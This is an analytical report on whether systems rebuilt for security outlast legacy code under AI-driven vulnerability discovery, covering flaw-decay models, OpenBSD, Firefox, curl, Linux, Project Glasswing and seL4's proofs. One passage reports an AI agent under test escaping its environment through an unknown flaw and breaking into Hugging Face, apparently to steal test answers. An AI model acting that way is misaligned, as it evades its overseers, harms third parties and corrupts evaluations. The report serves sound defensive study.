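# Do systems rebuilt for security outlast legacy systems under AI-assisted attack?

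## Rebuilding for security, and the claim that new code is soon as weak as old

Much of the software behind banks, power grids, phones and data centres is decades old. Programmers built it before current security methods existed and have changed it piece by piece since, which makes it what engineers call a legacy system. Any large legacy system contains vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not permit. Owners could live with this while finding a vulnerability took a rare expert weeks or months. AI models now do the same work cheaply and in bulk. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president for AI security, said that the company was handling about nine times as many CVEs a month as in March, CIO Dive reported. (A CVE is an entry in the public numbered register of vulnerabilities.)

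Some engineers want to replace critical systems with clean-slate designs, which are systems or components designed anew with security as a main requirement. Others make the reset claim, which is that a rebuild only swaps known flaws for unknown ones, so the new system soon becomes as weak as the old one.

Whether new code is soon as weak as old depends on the kind of flaw. A program is memory-safe if it never reads or writes memory it should not. C and C++, the languages of most older system software, do not enforce this, but Rust, a newer language, does, except in code the programmer marks as unsafe. In *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* (2025), twenty-one researchers from universities and industry attribute about two-thirds of critical vulnerabilities in every major body of system software to memory errors, a share that has held for more than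 two decades.

A logic flaw is a mistake in the rules a program follows, and memory safety does not prevent it. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, gives the example of a medical database that only doctors with US citizenship may read, but whose code also lets in nurse practitioners. If nobody wrote the rule down, reading the code will not reveal the error. A specification states such rules exactly. Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification under stated assumptions.

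The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. The trusted computing base is every part of a system, including hardware, whose failure could break the system's security. It always includes the kernel, and in an ordinary computer it includes much more.

### Four ways to rebuild

"Rebuilding" can mean four different things, and *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* groups the available technology in a similar way. The four approaches fail in different places, so an argument against one often does not apply to the others.

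Engineers can prove that code meets its specification. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (a kernel kept as small as possible) with a machine-checked proof. Such a proof rules out every behaviour that the specification forbids, including logic flaws, but only while its assumptions hold. Saxe imagines a program proved harmless when its data is safe, which then reads data from a trusted website that an attacker controls. The system is then open to attack even though the proof is still correct.

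Developers rebuilding a system can switch to a language such as Rust, whose compiler rejects most memory errors before the program runs. This takes far less work than a full proof of correctness, but logic flaws remain, and security also depends on the compiler and any code marked unsafe being correct.

Defenders can change the hardware. CHERI, a processor design, checks each memory access as a program runs and halts the program if the access is forbidden. The flaw stays in the source code, but an attacker who triggers it crashes the program instead of taking control of it. In *The Day After the Zero-Days*, Provos (2026) relays security researcher Dino Dai Zovi's observation that people may replace their devices faster than anyone can rewrite the world's C and C++.

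Or they can shrink the system and divide it into isolated compartments that each hold few rights. An intruder who takes over one compartment then gains little else, so fewer flaws matter, even though isolation itself removes hardly any of them.

US policy has backed most of this list. Black's *Reliability in Building Blocks for Secure Software* summarises a February 2024 White House report that recommended memory-safe languages, memory-safe hardware and formal methods.

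### The case that new code starts over

Joel Spolsky's *Things You Should Never Do, Part I* (2000) is the classic statement of the claim that new code is soon as weak as old, though its argument is mostly about business. It criticized the browser company Netscape for rewriting its product from scratch, which left it almost three years without a major release. Spolsky argued that programmers want to start over because reading code is harder than writing it, so old code looks like a mess. But he said the odd-looking lines are mostly fixes for bugs that each took weeks of real use to discover, such as a failure when memory runs low or when a user removes a floppy disk while it is in use. In his view, a rewrite throws that knowledge away, and the new team, probably made up of different people, will repeat most of the old mistakes and add some of its own.

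Louis Nyffenegger (2026), founder of the training company PentesterLab, applies the argument to security and gives its strongest recent version. He argues that mature software has survived years of hostile input, and he calls its strange branches and over-strict checks "scars". The test case is vinext, Cloudflare's AI-made reimplementation of the web framework Next.js, which took one engineer a week and about $1,100 of model usage. Within days, the security team at Vercel, which makes Next.js, had reported seven vulnerabilities in vinext, two of them critical. Another firm, Hacktron, ran an automated scanner and confirmed 24 findings. One of these arose because Next.js keeps responses to logged-in users out of the shared cache but does not document this rule. Vinext followed the published interface, lacked the rule, and served one user's private page to later visitors.

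Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of the file-transfer tool curl, gave a similar answer when two AI-assisted Rust versions of curl appeared in 2026, one at a stated cost of $8,600. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that writing code once "was never the big deal" and that time, users and feedback made curl what it is. The models could produce the Rust versions only because they had trained on curl's code and had thousands of its tests to check against.

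These are good arguments against careless rewriting, but weaker ones against clean-slate design. Next.js was already written in memory-safe languages, so copying it as vinext risked losing old lessons without ruling out any new kind of flaw. The missing rule was also in the old source, where a more careful rewrite could have found it. In a pseudonymous essay in *Patching the Dead*, telegraph-stego makes this the main reply to Spolsky, arguing that a model that can read the whole old codebase need not forget what the old programmers learned. That is too confident, since a check in the code does not record why someone put it there. Nyffenegger's more practical advice is to read every past CVE of the original, turn each into a test, and compare the two programs for differences. If that works, a rewrite loses old lessons only when it is done badly, and the reset claim then depends on the new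 flaws that rewriting introduces.

### The case that some flaws go for good

Defenders of rebuilding mostly start from how quickly AI can find vulnerabilities. Weston's keynote argued that faster patching means fighting attackers on their own terms, and that the engineering time AI saves should go into building safer software. In an interview for SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft looks beyond faster patching to safer software in the AI era* (2026), Weston called this "changing the physics". Weston also conceded that safe languages don't prevent some classes of flaw, and wants formal verification at the most critical boundaries. In *The Great Refactor* (2025), Bradley and Sastry proposed that the US government spend $100 million on using AI to move 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030. They acknowledge in an appendix that attackers would shift to other methods. Galois' *You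 Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* makes the strongest claim, calling proof "the last patch you need". Galois sells verification work, and the phrase leaves out all of Saxe's points about assumptions.

Provos reaches the same diagnosis from personal experience. In 1998 Provos introduced a bug into OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful review, and it stayed there for 27 years until an AI model found it. Yet Provos mostly recommends remedies that involve no rewriting, such as hardware login keys, servers that cannot open arbitrary outbound connections, and machines that run only approved programs. Each is meant to block a whole type of attack even if nobody has fixed the underlying bug.

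Some who reject the reset claim still don't favour rewriting old code. After AI models found hundreds of flaws in Firefox, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Mozilla's engineers cannot stop work to rewrite decades of C++. Google's position is between the two camps. Its *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) agreed with half of the reset claim, that code gets safer with age and so the benefit of rewriting it falls. It concluded that developers should leave old code mostly alone and write new code in safe languages, an approach that Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, credits with "durable and compounding gains". AI has since moved Google some way towards rewriting. Its *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using a model to turn giflib, an old C image library, into Rust.

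### A model of flaws coming and going

A little arithmetic shows where these positions really differ. Let N be the number of findable flaws in a system, a the number its developers add each year, and r the yearly rate at which defenders find and fix them, as a share of N. Then

dN/dt = a − rN

N stops changing when additions and fixes balance, at N = a/r. From a starting number N₀ the full path is

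N(t) = a/r + (N₀ − a/r) · e^(−rt)

A rebuild that leaves a and r unchanged alters only N₀, and the term containing N₀ shrinks toward zero over time. The reset claim is therefore correct under those conditions. For the same reason, a rewrite that starts out worse than the old system also recovers. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | a | r | N settles at | Time to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
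| Slow human search | 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 6.9 years |
| AI search | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.7 years |
| Slow search, 70% fewer new flaws | 30 | 0.1 | 300 | 6.9 years |
| AI search, 70% fewer new flaws | 30 | 1 | 30 | 0.7 years |

Suppose a careful rebuild starts with 200 flaws and a careless one with 3,000. Under slow search, the careful system has about 700 flaws after ten years and the careless one still has more than 1,700. Under AI search, both have 120 or fewer within five years. Fast search makes the starting point matter less, which weakens both the fear of new code and the hope for a fresh start, and a rebuild has a lasting benefit only if it lowers a.

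Real systems suggest rough values for these parameters. Google's simulation assumes that a vulnerability survives 2.5 years on average, which corresponds to r = 0.4 and makes new code about 7.4 times as flawed as five-year-old code. The 70% in the table is the share of vulnerabilities that Weston, and Bradley and Sastry, attribute to memory errors. That share varies between projects. According to an earlier post on daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg counted 61 "C mistakes" among curl's first 150 CVEs, or 41%, though the share was 51% among the serious ones. At 41%, the last row of the table would settle at 59 instead of 30.

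*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) presents a model related to this one that separates finding flaws from fixing them. Its pool of hidden flaws grows with each new one introduced. The pool shrinks when someone discovers a flaw, which then joins a repair backlog, or when the owners remove an undiscovered flaw by simplifying or retiring the code around it. Discovery empties the pool only if nobody introduces new flaws, so Mozilla's "finite" is right for code that doesn't change, but browsers keep changing. The model also implies that a small component nobody needs to change can have a value of *a* close to zero in any language.

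### What the model leaves out

N counts flaws regardless of who finds them first. Provos advises defenders to assume that attackers search just as well, since an openly available model driven by open-source tools also found the OpenBSD bug. A single r also doesn't fit every flaw. If all vulnerabilities decayed at Google's rate, about one in 50,000 would last 27 years, as the OpenBSD bug did. One bug proves little about averages, but it suggests that some flaws are much harder for people to find than others, and that only a new kind of search finds them in old code.

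Fixing flaws is also slower than finding them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) places the bottleneck in checking reports, writing patches and shipping them, especially in open-source projects that get more reports without getting more maintainers. A patch also protects customers only after they install it. Bruce Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) notes that many connected devices have no security team and some cannot take patches at all, so r is near zero for those devices regardless of what AI can find.

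AI can also write patches, but their quality is disputed. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026) reports a study by the company 1Password in which models fully repaired complex vulnerabilities, without materially changing how the program behaved, only 26% of the time. In 54% of cases they left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. Critics answered that some of the prompts had told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbidden them to test. They counted 86% of the patches as blocking the supplied attack, though a patch can do that without fully repairing the flaw. Patch quality affects the figures in the table because any new flaw needs a fix too. If one fix in five introduces a new flaw, the 100 in the table becomes 125.

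Speeding up attack and defence equally can still leave defenders worse off. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models attackers who multiply around each open vulnerability while defenders work through a queue of patches. The expected total of successful attacks stays finite only while attackers multiply more slowly than defenders discover flaws and more slowly than defenders patch them. Accelerating both sides by the same factor can shift the defenders' bottleneck so that the total no longer has a limit.

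The most serious omission is that an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 5% chance of reaching each flaw before the defenders do, independently of the rest. With 100 flaws, the attacker almost certainly gets at least one. With 30 the chance is still 79%, and with three it is 14%. For a system that a capable state wants to enter, cutting new flaws by 70% therefore helps much less than it seems to, unless isolation also makes most of the remaining flaws useless. In practice, attackers have used few of the flaws available to them. Weston counted about 90 exploits seen in real attacks each year, against tens of thousands of documented vulnerabilities, and most break-ins began with stolen passwords or deception. Weston expects AI to end the scarcity of exploits. Neither AI nor a rebuild will stop attackers from getting in through stolen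 passwords or deception.

### What would count as evidence

Raw CVE counts are weak evidence on this question. In the model, defenders fix rN flaws each year. When r rises from 0.1 to 1, yearly fixes jump from 100 to 1,000 and then fall back to 100, though developers write code as they did before. A burst of reports against an old system, or against a new one that has just attracted attention, is therefore consistent with either view. The level after the burst is more informative, because once N has settled, yearly fixes equal a, whatever r is.

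The reset claim would gain support if rebuilt systems, after some years of equally hard searching, still had as many new vulnerabilities found per line of code as the old ones, or if memory errors vanished and logic flaws rose to fill the gap. A falling *share* of memory errors is therefore weak evidence against the claim unless total vulnerabilities also fall. Better evidence against it would be a kind of flaw that disappears from new code and stays absent under AI search, with no matching rise in other flaws. The evidence would be stronger still if skilled attackers failed to break in despite having full access to the source code and every incentive to succeed.

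A vulnerability would count heavily against formal verification if it appeared in the code a proof covers while all the proof's assumptions held. A vulnerability in the unproved code next to it would not invalidate the proof, but it could still let an attacker in, and in that case the trusted computing base was larger than the builders had claimed.

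## Old code under AI search: OpenBSD, Linux, Firefox and curl

To judge whether rebuilding helps, we need to know how old systems fare without it. Researchers had studied this for about twenty years before AI search arrived, and at first they disagreed about whether old code improves at all. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for years. If so, finding and patching those flaws would have left the software hardly any safer.

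### How code aged before AI

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), answered with a closer study of OpenBSD. They chose it because its developers had long put security first, so if it showed no improvement, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 through the source history to the versions that introduced them. Eighty-seven, or 62%, were already in the first version studied. Unchanged lines from that version still made up 61% of the code at the end of the study period, so the old code was, line for line, about as flawed as the rest.

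Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, but half of the flaws found took at least 2.6 years to surface. Ozment and Schechter also fitted a statistical model from reliability engineering, in which the expected number of reports per day dropped from 0.051 to 0.024. The model implied that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws, leaving about 42 undiscovered.

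In the a/r model, developers add *a* flaws each year, and defenders find and fix a share *r* of the stock. This body of old code is fixed, so *a* is zero and the stock should decay. The fall from 0.051 to 0.024 over seven and a half years gives an *r* of about 0.1, and the fall from 58 to 28 gives about 0.2. Both values are rough, because a simple exponential curve did not fit the data and nobody had recorded how hard people were looking for flaws.

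The study gives little reason to expect newer code to be safer. Code that arrived with version 2.4 had 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, against 8.6 for the original code. Some of the newer code was security software such as OpenSSL, which attracts people looking for flaws. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to 2020 and added 1,630 vulnerabilities from nine years of Firefox. Both systems became safer with age because of years of fixing. Current developers did not necessarily write safer code than earlier ones, and there was little sign of a lower *a*.

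New software looks better than old for a while. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) compared the time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable vulnerability with the time from the first to the second, across 700 releases of 38 widely used programs. The first interval was longer in 62% of releases, although one would expect it to be shorter because the easiest flaws are still in the code. The median first interval was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54. Clark and colleagues called this the honeymoon effect.

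They attribute this to familiarity, since people need time to learn a system before they can find its flaws, and reused code gives them a head start. Of the first flaws to appear after a release, 77% also affected earlier versions, so they had been missed at least once and were probably not easy to find. Familiarity can also distort comparisons between old and new systems. Microsoft credited its new development process with a 45% improvement because Windows Vista had 66 vulnerabilities in its first year, while Windows XP had 119 in the same period. But XP was by then six years old, and it had only 28 in its own first year.

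So r starts low for new code and rises as people learn it, which means that few CVEs in a rebuilt system's first year or two are weak evidence of security. AI search probably shortens the honeymoon, since a model can read an unfamiliar codebase in hours. The honeymoon lasted days for vinext, Cloudflare's AI-made copy of Next.js.

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues made the broadest measurement of r before AI search in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022). They linked 5,914 CVEs in eleven open-source C and C++ projects to the changes that fixed them, then used the version history to estimate when the faulty lines were written. Single estimates could be off by years, but the averages were more accurate. On 1,171 flaws whose origin maintainers or researchers had already established, the method overestimated the mean lifetime by 117 days. Across all projects, a vulnerability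 lasted 1,501 days on average, about four years. The lifetimes closely followed an exponential curve, as a constant r would produce, and the mean corresponds to an r of 0.24.

| Project | Mean lifetime in days | Implied r per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 758 | 0.48 |
| Firefox | 1,339 | 0.27 |
| Linux kernel | 1,733 | 0.21 |
| OpenSSL | 2,602 | 0.14 |
| tcpdump | 3,169 | 0.12 |

These values flatter the defenders, because flaws that nobody had found by the end of the study do not enter the averages.

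The flaws that developers fixed in a given year were also getting older, by about 43 days per year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought it more likely that developers were adding flaws about as fast as before, in codebases that were getting older. If developers had instead been fixing flaws faster than they added them, leaving mostly old ones, young flaws should have become scarcer and the shape of the curve should have changed, but it stayed exponential. More encouragingly, vulnerable lines were younger than code in general, and in Chromium the gap was growing, which suggests that the oldest parts of a program can mature.

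They also looked for the effect of fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing spread through open-source projects from about 2016. They expected a burst of old flaws to be found in Linux, followed by shorter flaw lifetimes, but saw neither. New fuzzing tools kept finding old flaws in parts of the kernel that earlier tools had already covered.

### OpenBSD and Firefox in 2026

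AI search turned up old flaws in the same way, but far more of them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe using Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released to the public. They gave it a program's source code in an isolated container and a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. Each run focused on a different file, and they started with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain a vulnerability. A final run checked whether a reported flaw was real and important.

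About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total. They found the 27-year-old flaw, which allowed a remote attacker to crash the machine, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The 2006 model's estimate of 42 undiscovered flaws covered only those that people would eventually have found by searching as they did then, so a new kind of search can raise that number.

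Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old memory error in FFmpeg, a video library that fuzzers had tested for years. Every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it had fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then tested Mythos Preview and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic: Mythos finds more than 10,000 software flaws in first month* (2026). That is about eighteen months' worth of fixes in one release, since Shi and colleagues' Firefox total works out at about 180 a year. The later total shows that the first search left many vulnerabilities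 unfound, but the two searches differed in length and staffing, so the twelvefold rise is not a clean measure of the difference between the models.

The two models differed even more in their ability to turn flaws into attacks. Carlini and colleagues had both write exploits for flaws in an already patched version of Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

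### What Project Glasswing's totals mean

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects early access to Mythos Preview for defence. CyberScoop reported that the project had produced more than 10,000 findings of high or critical severity within about a month. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems. Partners usually patch their own software without announcing how each flaw was found, so outsiders can follow only the open-source part of the project.

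Coopersmith (2026) relayed the first public figures for that part in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Garrity (2026) recorded the September figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The newest figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| 2026 | Candidate flaws | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
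| Early September | 26,153 | 2,096 | 202 (narrow count) |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 (217 on the narrow count) |

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, uses the narrow count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and calls the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's and explained the gap. The narrow count of 217 covers findings that Anthropic's ledger lists as fixed, while the wider count of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since published a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The wider count is the better measure of repair, and by that count maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported to them, up from 6% in May.

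Anthropic's true-positive rate of 94.2% needs a similar correction, because it covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms have checked, about 17% of the total. It also counts duplicates as valid, along with flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Anthropic sends the most severe findings for checking first, so the unchecked ones may well be of lower quality.

Severity is in dispute too. In April, contractors hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. Cornelißen cites a later comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained in June that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic would not release details. It is safest to treat the 37,966 as leads. The 629 patches are solid evidence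 of old flaws, but they give only a minimum count.

### Linux and curl

Linux kernel CVE counts need even more care. *432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Schaumann, 2026) points out that the kernel project published 432 CVEs in about 31 hours on 19 and 20 July. It had already published more than 40 that month. The project has issued its own CVE numbers since 2024, and its team gives one to almost any bug fix that might affect security. The team reasons that nearly any kernel bug could be exploitable and that nobody can reliably tell which ones are when the fix goes in. Many other projects assign a number only after somebody judges a flaw to be a vulnerability. A large batch of kernel CVEs may therefore mean only that the team has worked through a backlog of fixes, so the 432 CVEs don't measure how many new ways into Linux AI had found.

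Schaumann complained that no administrator can rank 432 kernel changes by urgency, and that a language model asked to do it might pick a dozen one day and 25 others the next. Updating every machine every week would avoid the need to rank them, but Schaumann, like many administrators, cannot do that.

A human found the Linux kernel flaw nicknamed "Bad Epoll", which Mythos had missed when it reviewed the same code. Even when a strong model reports no flaws, an attacker who searches differently may still find one.

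Among public projects, curl may be the closest to running out of flaws. When somebody ran Mythos on its 176,000 lines of C in May, its developers had already spent eight to ten months scanning the code with other AI tools. Those scans had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVEs. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports that Mythos listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After hours of work, curl's security team dismissed three as false alarms and one as an ordinary bug, leaving one low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, but that AI tools in general find far more than older analysers did. Stenberg also thought that new flaws in curl were slowly becoming harder to find.

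Mythos reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl, although mistakes typical of C had caused many of the project's earlier CVEs. Its report attributed this partly to rules the developers had built into the code, such as buffers with a fixed maximum size and number-parsing functions that always take an upper limit. One scan cannot prove that no memory errors remain. Still, rules like these lower the risk of such errors without a change of language, so curl is evidence against the view that only a rewrite can do so.

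In May Stenberg wrote, "We have not reached the end of this yet". In October Anthropic opened a scanning service to open-source projects. The service sends unchecked reports to maintainers who want them, and VulnCheck counted 34 published ones on curl. The curl team had rejected 19 and confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, with nine still to assess. Cornelißen notes that by 26 October so many reports were arriving from all sources that the curl team began accepting low- and medium-severity ones only as public issues. Finding six more vulnerabilities after so many scans shows that Stenberg was right. All six were minor, as one would expect if most of the serious ones had already gone.

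### Estimating how many flaws are left

Overlap between searches offers another way to judge how much remains. Biologists count the fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them, then checking how many fish in a second catch carry marks. The method is called capture and recapture, and it works for software flaws too if two searches are independent. Suppose one team finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m flaws are on both lists. The second team should find the same share of the first team's flaws as of all N flaws, so m/n₁ ≈ n₂/N, and

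N ≈ n₁ · n₂ / m

If the teams find 50 and 40 flaws with 20 in common, the estimated total is 100. Together they have found 70, so about 30 remain.

The trouble is that searches are rarely independent. Let p and q be the two teams' chances of finding a particular flaw. These differ from flaw to flaw, with averages p̄ and q̄ and covariance c. The expected overlap is then N(p̄q̄ + c), and for large N the formula gives roughly

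N / (1 + c / (p̄q̄))

When flaws that are easy for one team are also easy for the other, c is positive and the estimate is too low, and it can be far too low. For example, suppose there are 1,000 flaws, of which 200 are easy (each team has an 80% chance of finding each one) and 800 are hard (a 5% chance). Each team finds about 200, with about 130 in common, so the formula gives a total of 308. Together the teams have found 270, so they would conclude that 38 are left, when the true number is 730.

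AI searchers probably resemble each other more than human ones do, because developers train models on much of the same public code and the same past CVEs, and users tend to point them at the same suspicious-looking files. This similarity increases the overlap between their finds and makes the estimate of remaining bugs too low. If each search covers different files, as Carlini and colleagues' runs did, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high. A second searcher therefore improves the estimate most when it works on the same code by quite different methods, so a human find such as Bad Epoll is more informative than another find by a similar model.

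Data on how often different searchers find the same flaws are still poor. By June VulnCheck had noticed patches that predated Anthropic's reports, and an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had found and fixed first. By November Anthropic's ledger listed more than 1,650 duplicates, up from two in September. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the timing of updates may explain much of the increase. The duplicates make up 4% of all candidates, or about a third of the reported flaws if every duplicate was among those. Depending on which figure is used, other searchers would have found very little of what exists or a good deal of it. A usable estimate would need full lists from two searches of the same version of the same program.

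### Is old code running out of flaws?

In a blog post of 14 September 2026, Schneier forecast that vulnerability counts would keep rising as AI improves and then fall "as they run out of vulnerabilities to find". He left open how high the peak would be and when it would come. Under the *a/r* model, the count would also rise and then fall, but it would level off at *a* instead of zero.

The vulnerability count in Microsoft's monthly security updates had not peaked by then. Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday* (2025) counted 172 vulnerabilities in October 2025, and Ullrich's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday for November 2025* (2025) counted 80 a month later. Bicer's *Patch Tuesday June 2026* (2026) counted 198 in June 2026. Schneier gives 570 for July, about 620 for August and roughly 972 for September. Analysts count these updates in slightly different ways, but those differences can't explain a rise this steep.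 If r had jumped once and then stayed constant, the monthly count would have started to fall immediately as the stock shrank. It kept rising, so search was still improving, or Microsoft was giving it more resources, faster than the stock was shrinking.

The autumn figures show no turning point either. Anthropic's list of candidates grew by about 29 a day between late May and early September and by about 215 a day from then to 2 November. Part of that growth came from projects nobody had scanned before, so it is weak evidence about any single program. In October the maintainers of PHP, the old and very widely used web language, fixed two critical memory-handling flaws that together put every PHP installation serving web pages at risk.

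Showing that a program is running out of bugs would require searching it repeatedly with the same tools and effort and finding fewer each time. The closest public example is curl, where the severity of the bugs found fell sooner than their number. In Firefox, the second search found more bugs than the first because it used a much better model. Owners of old code cannot know whether the next model will also find more bugs in theirs. Unless they can prove the code correct, which AI now helps to do for some existing libraries, they have little choice but to keep searching.

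### Slow patches and confirmed attacks

Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, or about 1,200 a year. Over the same months, the backlog of unpatched reports grew from about 1,500 to almost 4,500, averaging between 2,000 and 3,000. Dividing the yearly number of patches by the average backlog gives a repair rate of roughly 0.5 a year. Even if AI found every flaw on the day a developer wrote it, r could not exceed 0.5 for these projects, which is about twice the average that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured before AI search. Maintainers would have to repair flaws faster to reach the r of 1 that fast search seems to make possible.

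Anthropic says the industry convention is to publish a flaw's details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. At a repair rate of 0.5, only about one flaw in nine would have a patch within 90 days.

Well-staffed owners do much better. Mozilla, for example, shipped 271 fixes in one release. Careful reporting also helps. Cornelißen runs a small AI search project that checks every finding and attaches reproducible evidence before contacting anyone. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. This small, self-reported sample suggests that Glasswing's backlog is partly due to the volume and quality of the reports, and not only to slow maintainers. Anthropic itself calls human review "the rate limiting step".

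A fix in the source code may not reach users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses flaws that developers have fixed in a project's main branch but not in the versions people run. Searching for such gaps, once very hard, is now easy. Anil Madhavapeddy argues that AI agents can build working exploits from the public traces a fix leaves, so keeping a flaw quiet until the release protects users less than it did (article summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure*, 2026). Schneier's September post describes the time left for patching as "immediately".

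Microsoft's Secure Boot, which is meant to stop tampered software from loading when a computer starts, shows how long known flaws can remain exploitable. Researchers at the security firm ESET found 11 signed start-up components with known defects that Microsoft had never revoked. Anyone with one of these components could bypass Secure Boot, and Schneier reports that this was possible for 13 of the system's 14 years. The defects were already public, so better search would not have helped.

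Confirmed attacks remain rare by comparison. By 9 November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knew of two (0.45%) that attackers had used, which is in line with Weston's count of exploits. Two cases are too few to show whether AI-found flaws are more or less dangerous than others, and a list of known exploits omits attacks that nobody noticed.

Defenders also heard about these 442 flaws before attackers did. Flaws that an attacker finds first are more dangerous, and in July 2026 an AI agent found one without anyone intending it to. OpenAI was testing the agent's hacking ability when it used a previously unknown flaw in a software-download proxy to escape its test environment. It then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the test answers. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions over four and a half days.

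## The seL4 kernel: what its proof covers and what it leaves out

Owners of old code keep searching for flaws because they cannot know how many are left. A proof can settle this for the code it covers, and seL4 was the first operating-system kernel whose source code had such a proof. On 29 July 2009 its developers completed a machine-checked proof that the kernel's C code meets its specification. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented the proof in *seL4* and stated that it assumed the compiler, assembly code and hardware were correct. Later work has removed the compiler assumption for some processors.

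### A small kernel that hands out capabilities

The seL4 kernel has between 10,000 and 12,000 lines of code, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), an overview by one of the kernel's creators. Linux has about 40 million. The developers kept seL4 small by leaving out everything that can run without full control of the hardware. File systems, network code and device drivers run as ordinary programs, each in its own memory, so an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically gain access to the others.

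A program on seL4 needs a capability to use any object, such as a page of memory or a message channel. A capability is a token that identifies one object and sets what its holder may do with it. Programs cannot forge capabilities, because the kernel stores them where programs cannot write, and programs refer to them only by their position in a list. A program can pass on a copy of a capability with the same rights or fewer, and can later cancel that copy.

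Suppose a web server needs another program to sign documents with a secret key. The designer gives the web server a capability for the channel to the signing program, but none for the memory that holds the key. An attacker who takes over the web server can then request signatures but cannot read the key.

Capabilities also prevent a caller with no rights to an object from tricking a more privileged service into acting on it, which most systems, including Linux, allow. On seL4, the caller must give the service a capability for that object. Similarly, a program that wants a new kernel object must supply the memory from its own share, because the kernel has no common pool to draw from. This prevents any program from starving the others by making the kernel run out of memory.

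### From security properties to machine code

An invented example shows how the proofs fit together. A program asks the kernel to store a value in slot *i* of a 16-slot table. Under the specification, slot *i* changes if *i* is between 0 and 15 and the caller holds a capability to write to the table. Otherwise, the caller gets an error and nothing changes. If the programmer forgets to check *i*, a request for slot 20 overwrites memory beyond the table. This kind of memory error, called an out-of-bounds write, is very common.

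The central proof, of functional correctness, rules this out. Let *a* be a state in the specification and *c* a state of the C program, and let R(a, c) mean that *c* correctly represents *a*. The proof establishes that

if R(a, c) holds and the C code moves from c to c′, then the specification allows a move from a to some a′ with R(a′, c′)

For slot 20 the specification allows only an error, but the faulty C code changes other memory, so no a′ matches and the developers cannot finish the proof until they add the check. A test would find this error only if it tried a bad value of *i*, while the proof covers every value and every state the kernel can reach. For the same reason, the proved code has no stack overflows, crashes or behaviour that C leaves undefined.

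The specification itself could be wrong. If its writer forgot the condition about holding a capability, C code that lets anyone write to the table would still match it. The developers therefore also proved that, under the specification, no program can change data without authority (integrity), learn information without authority (confidentiality), or cut off another program's access to its resources (availability). If the specification lacked the capability check, the integrity proof would fail.

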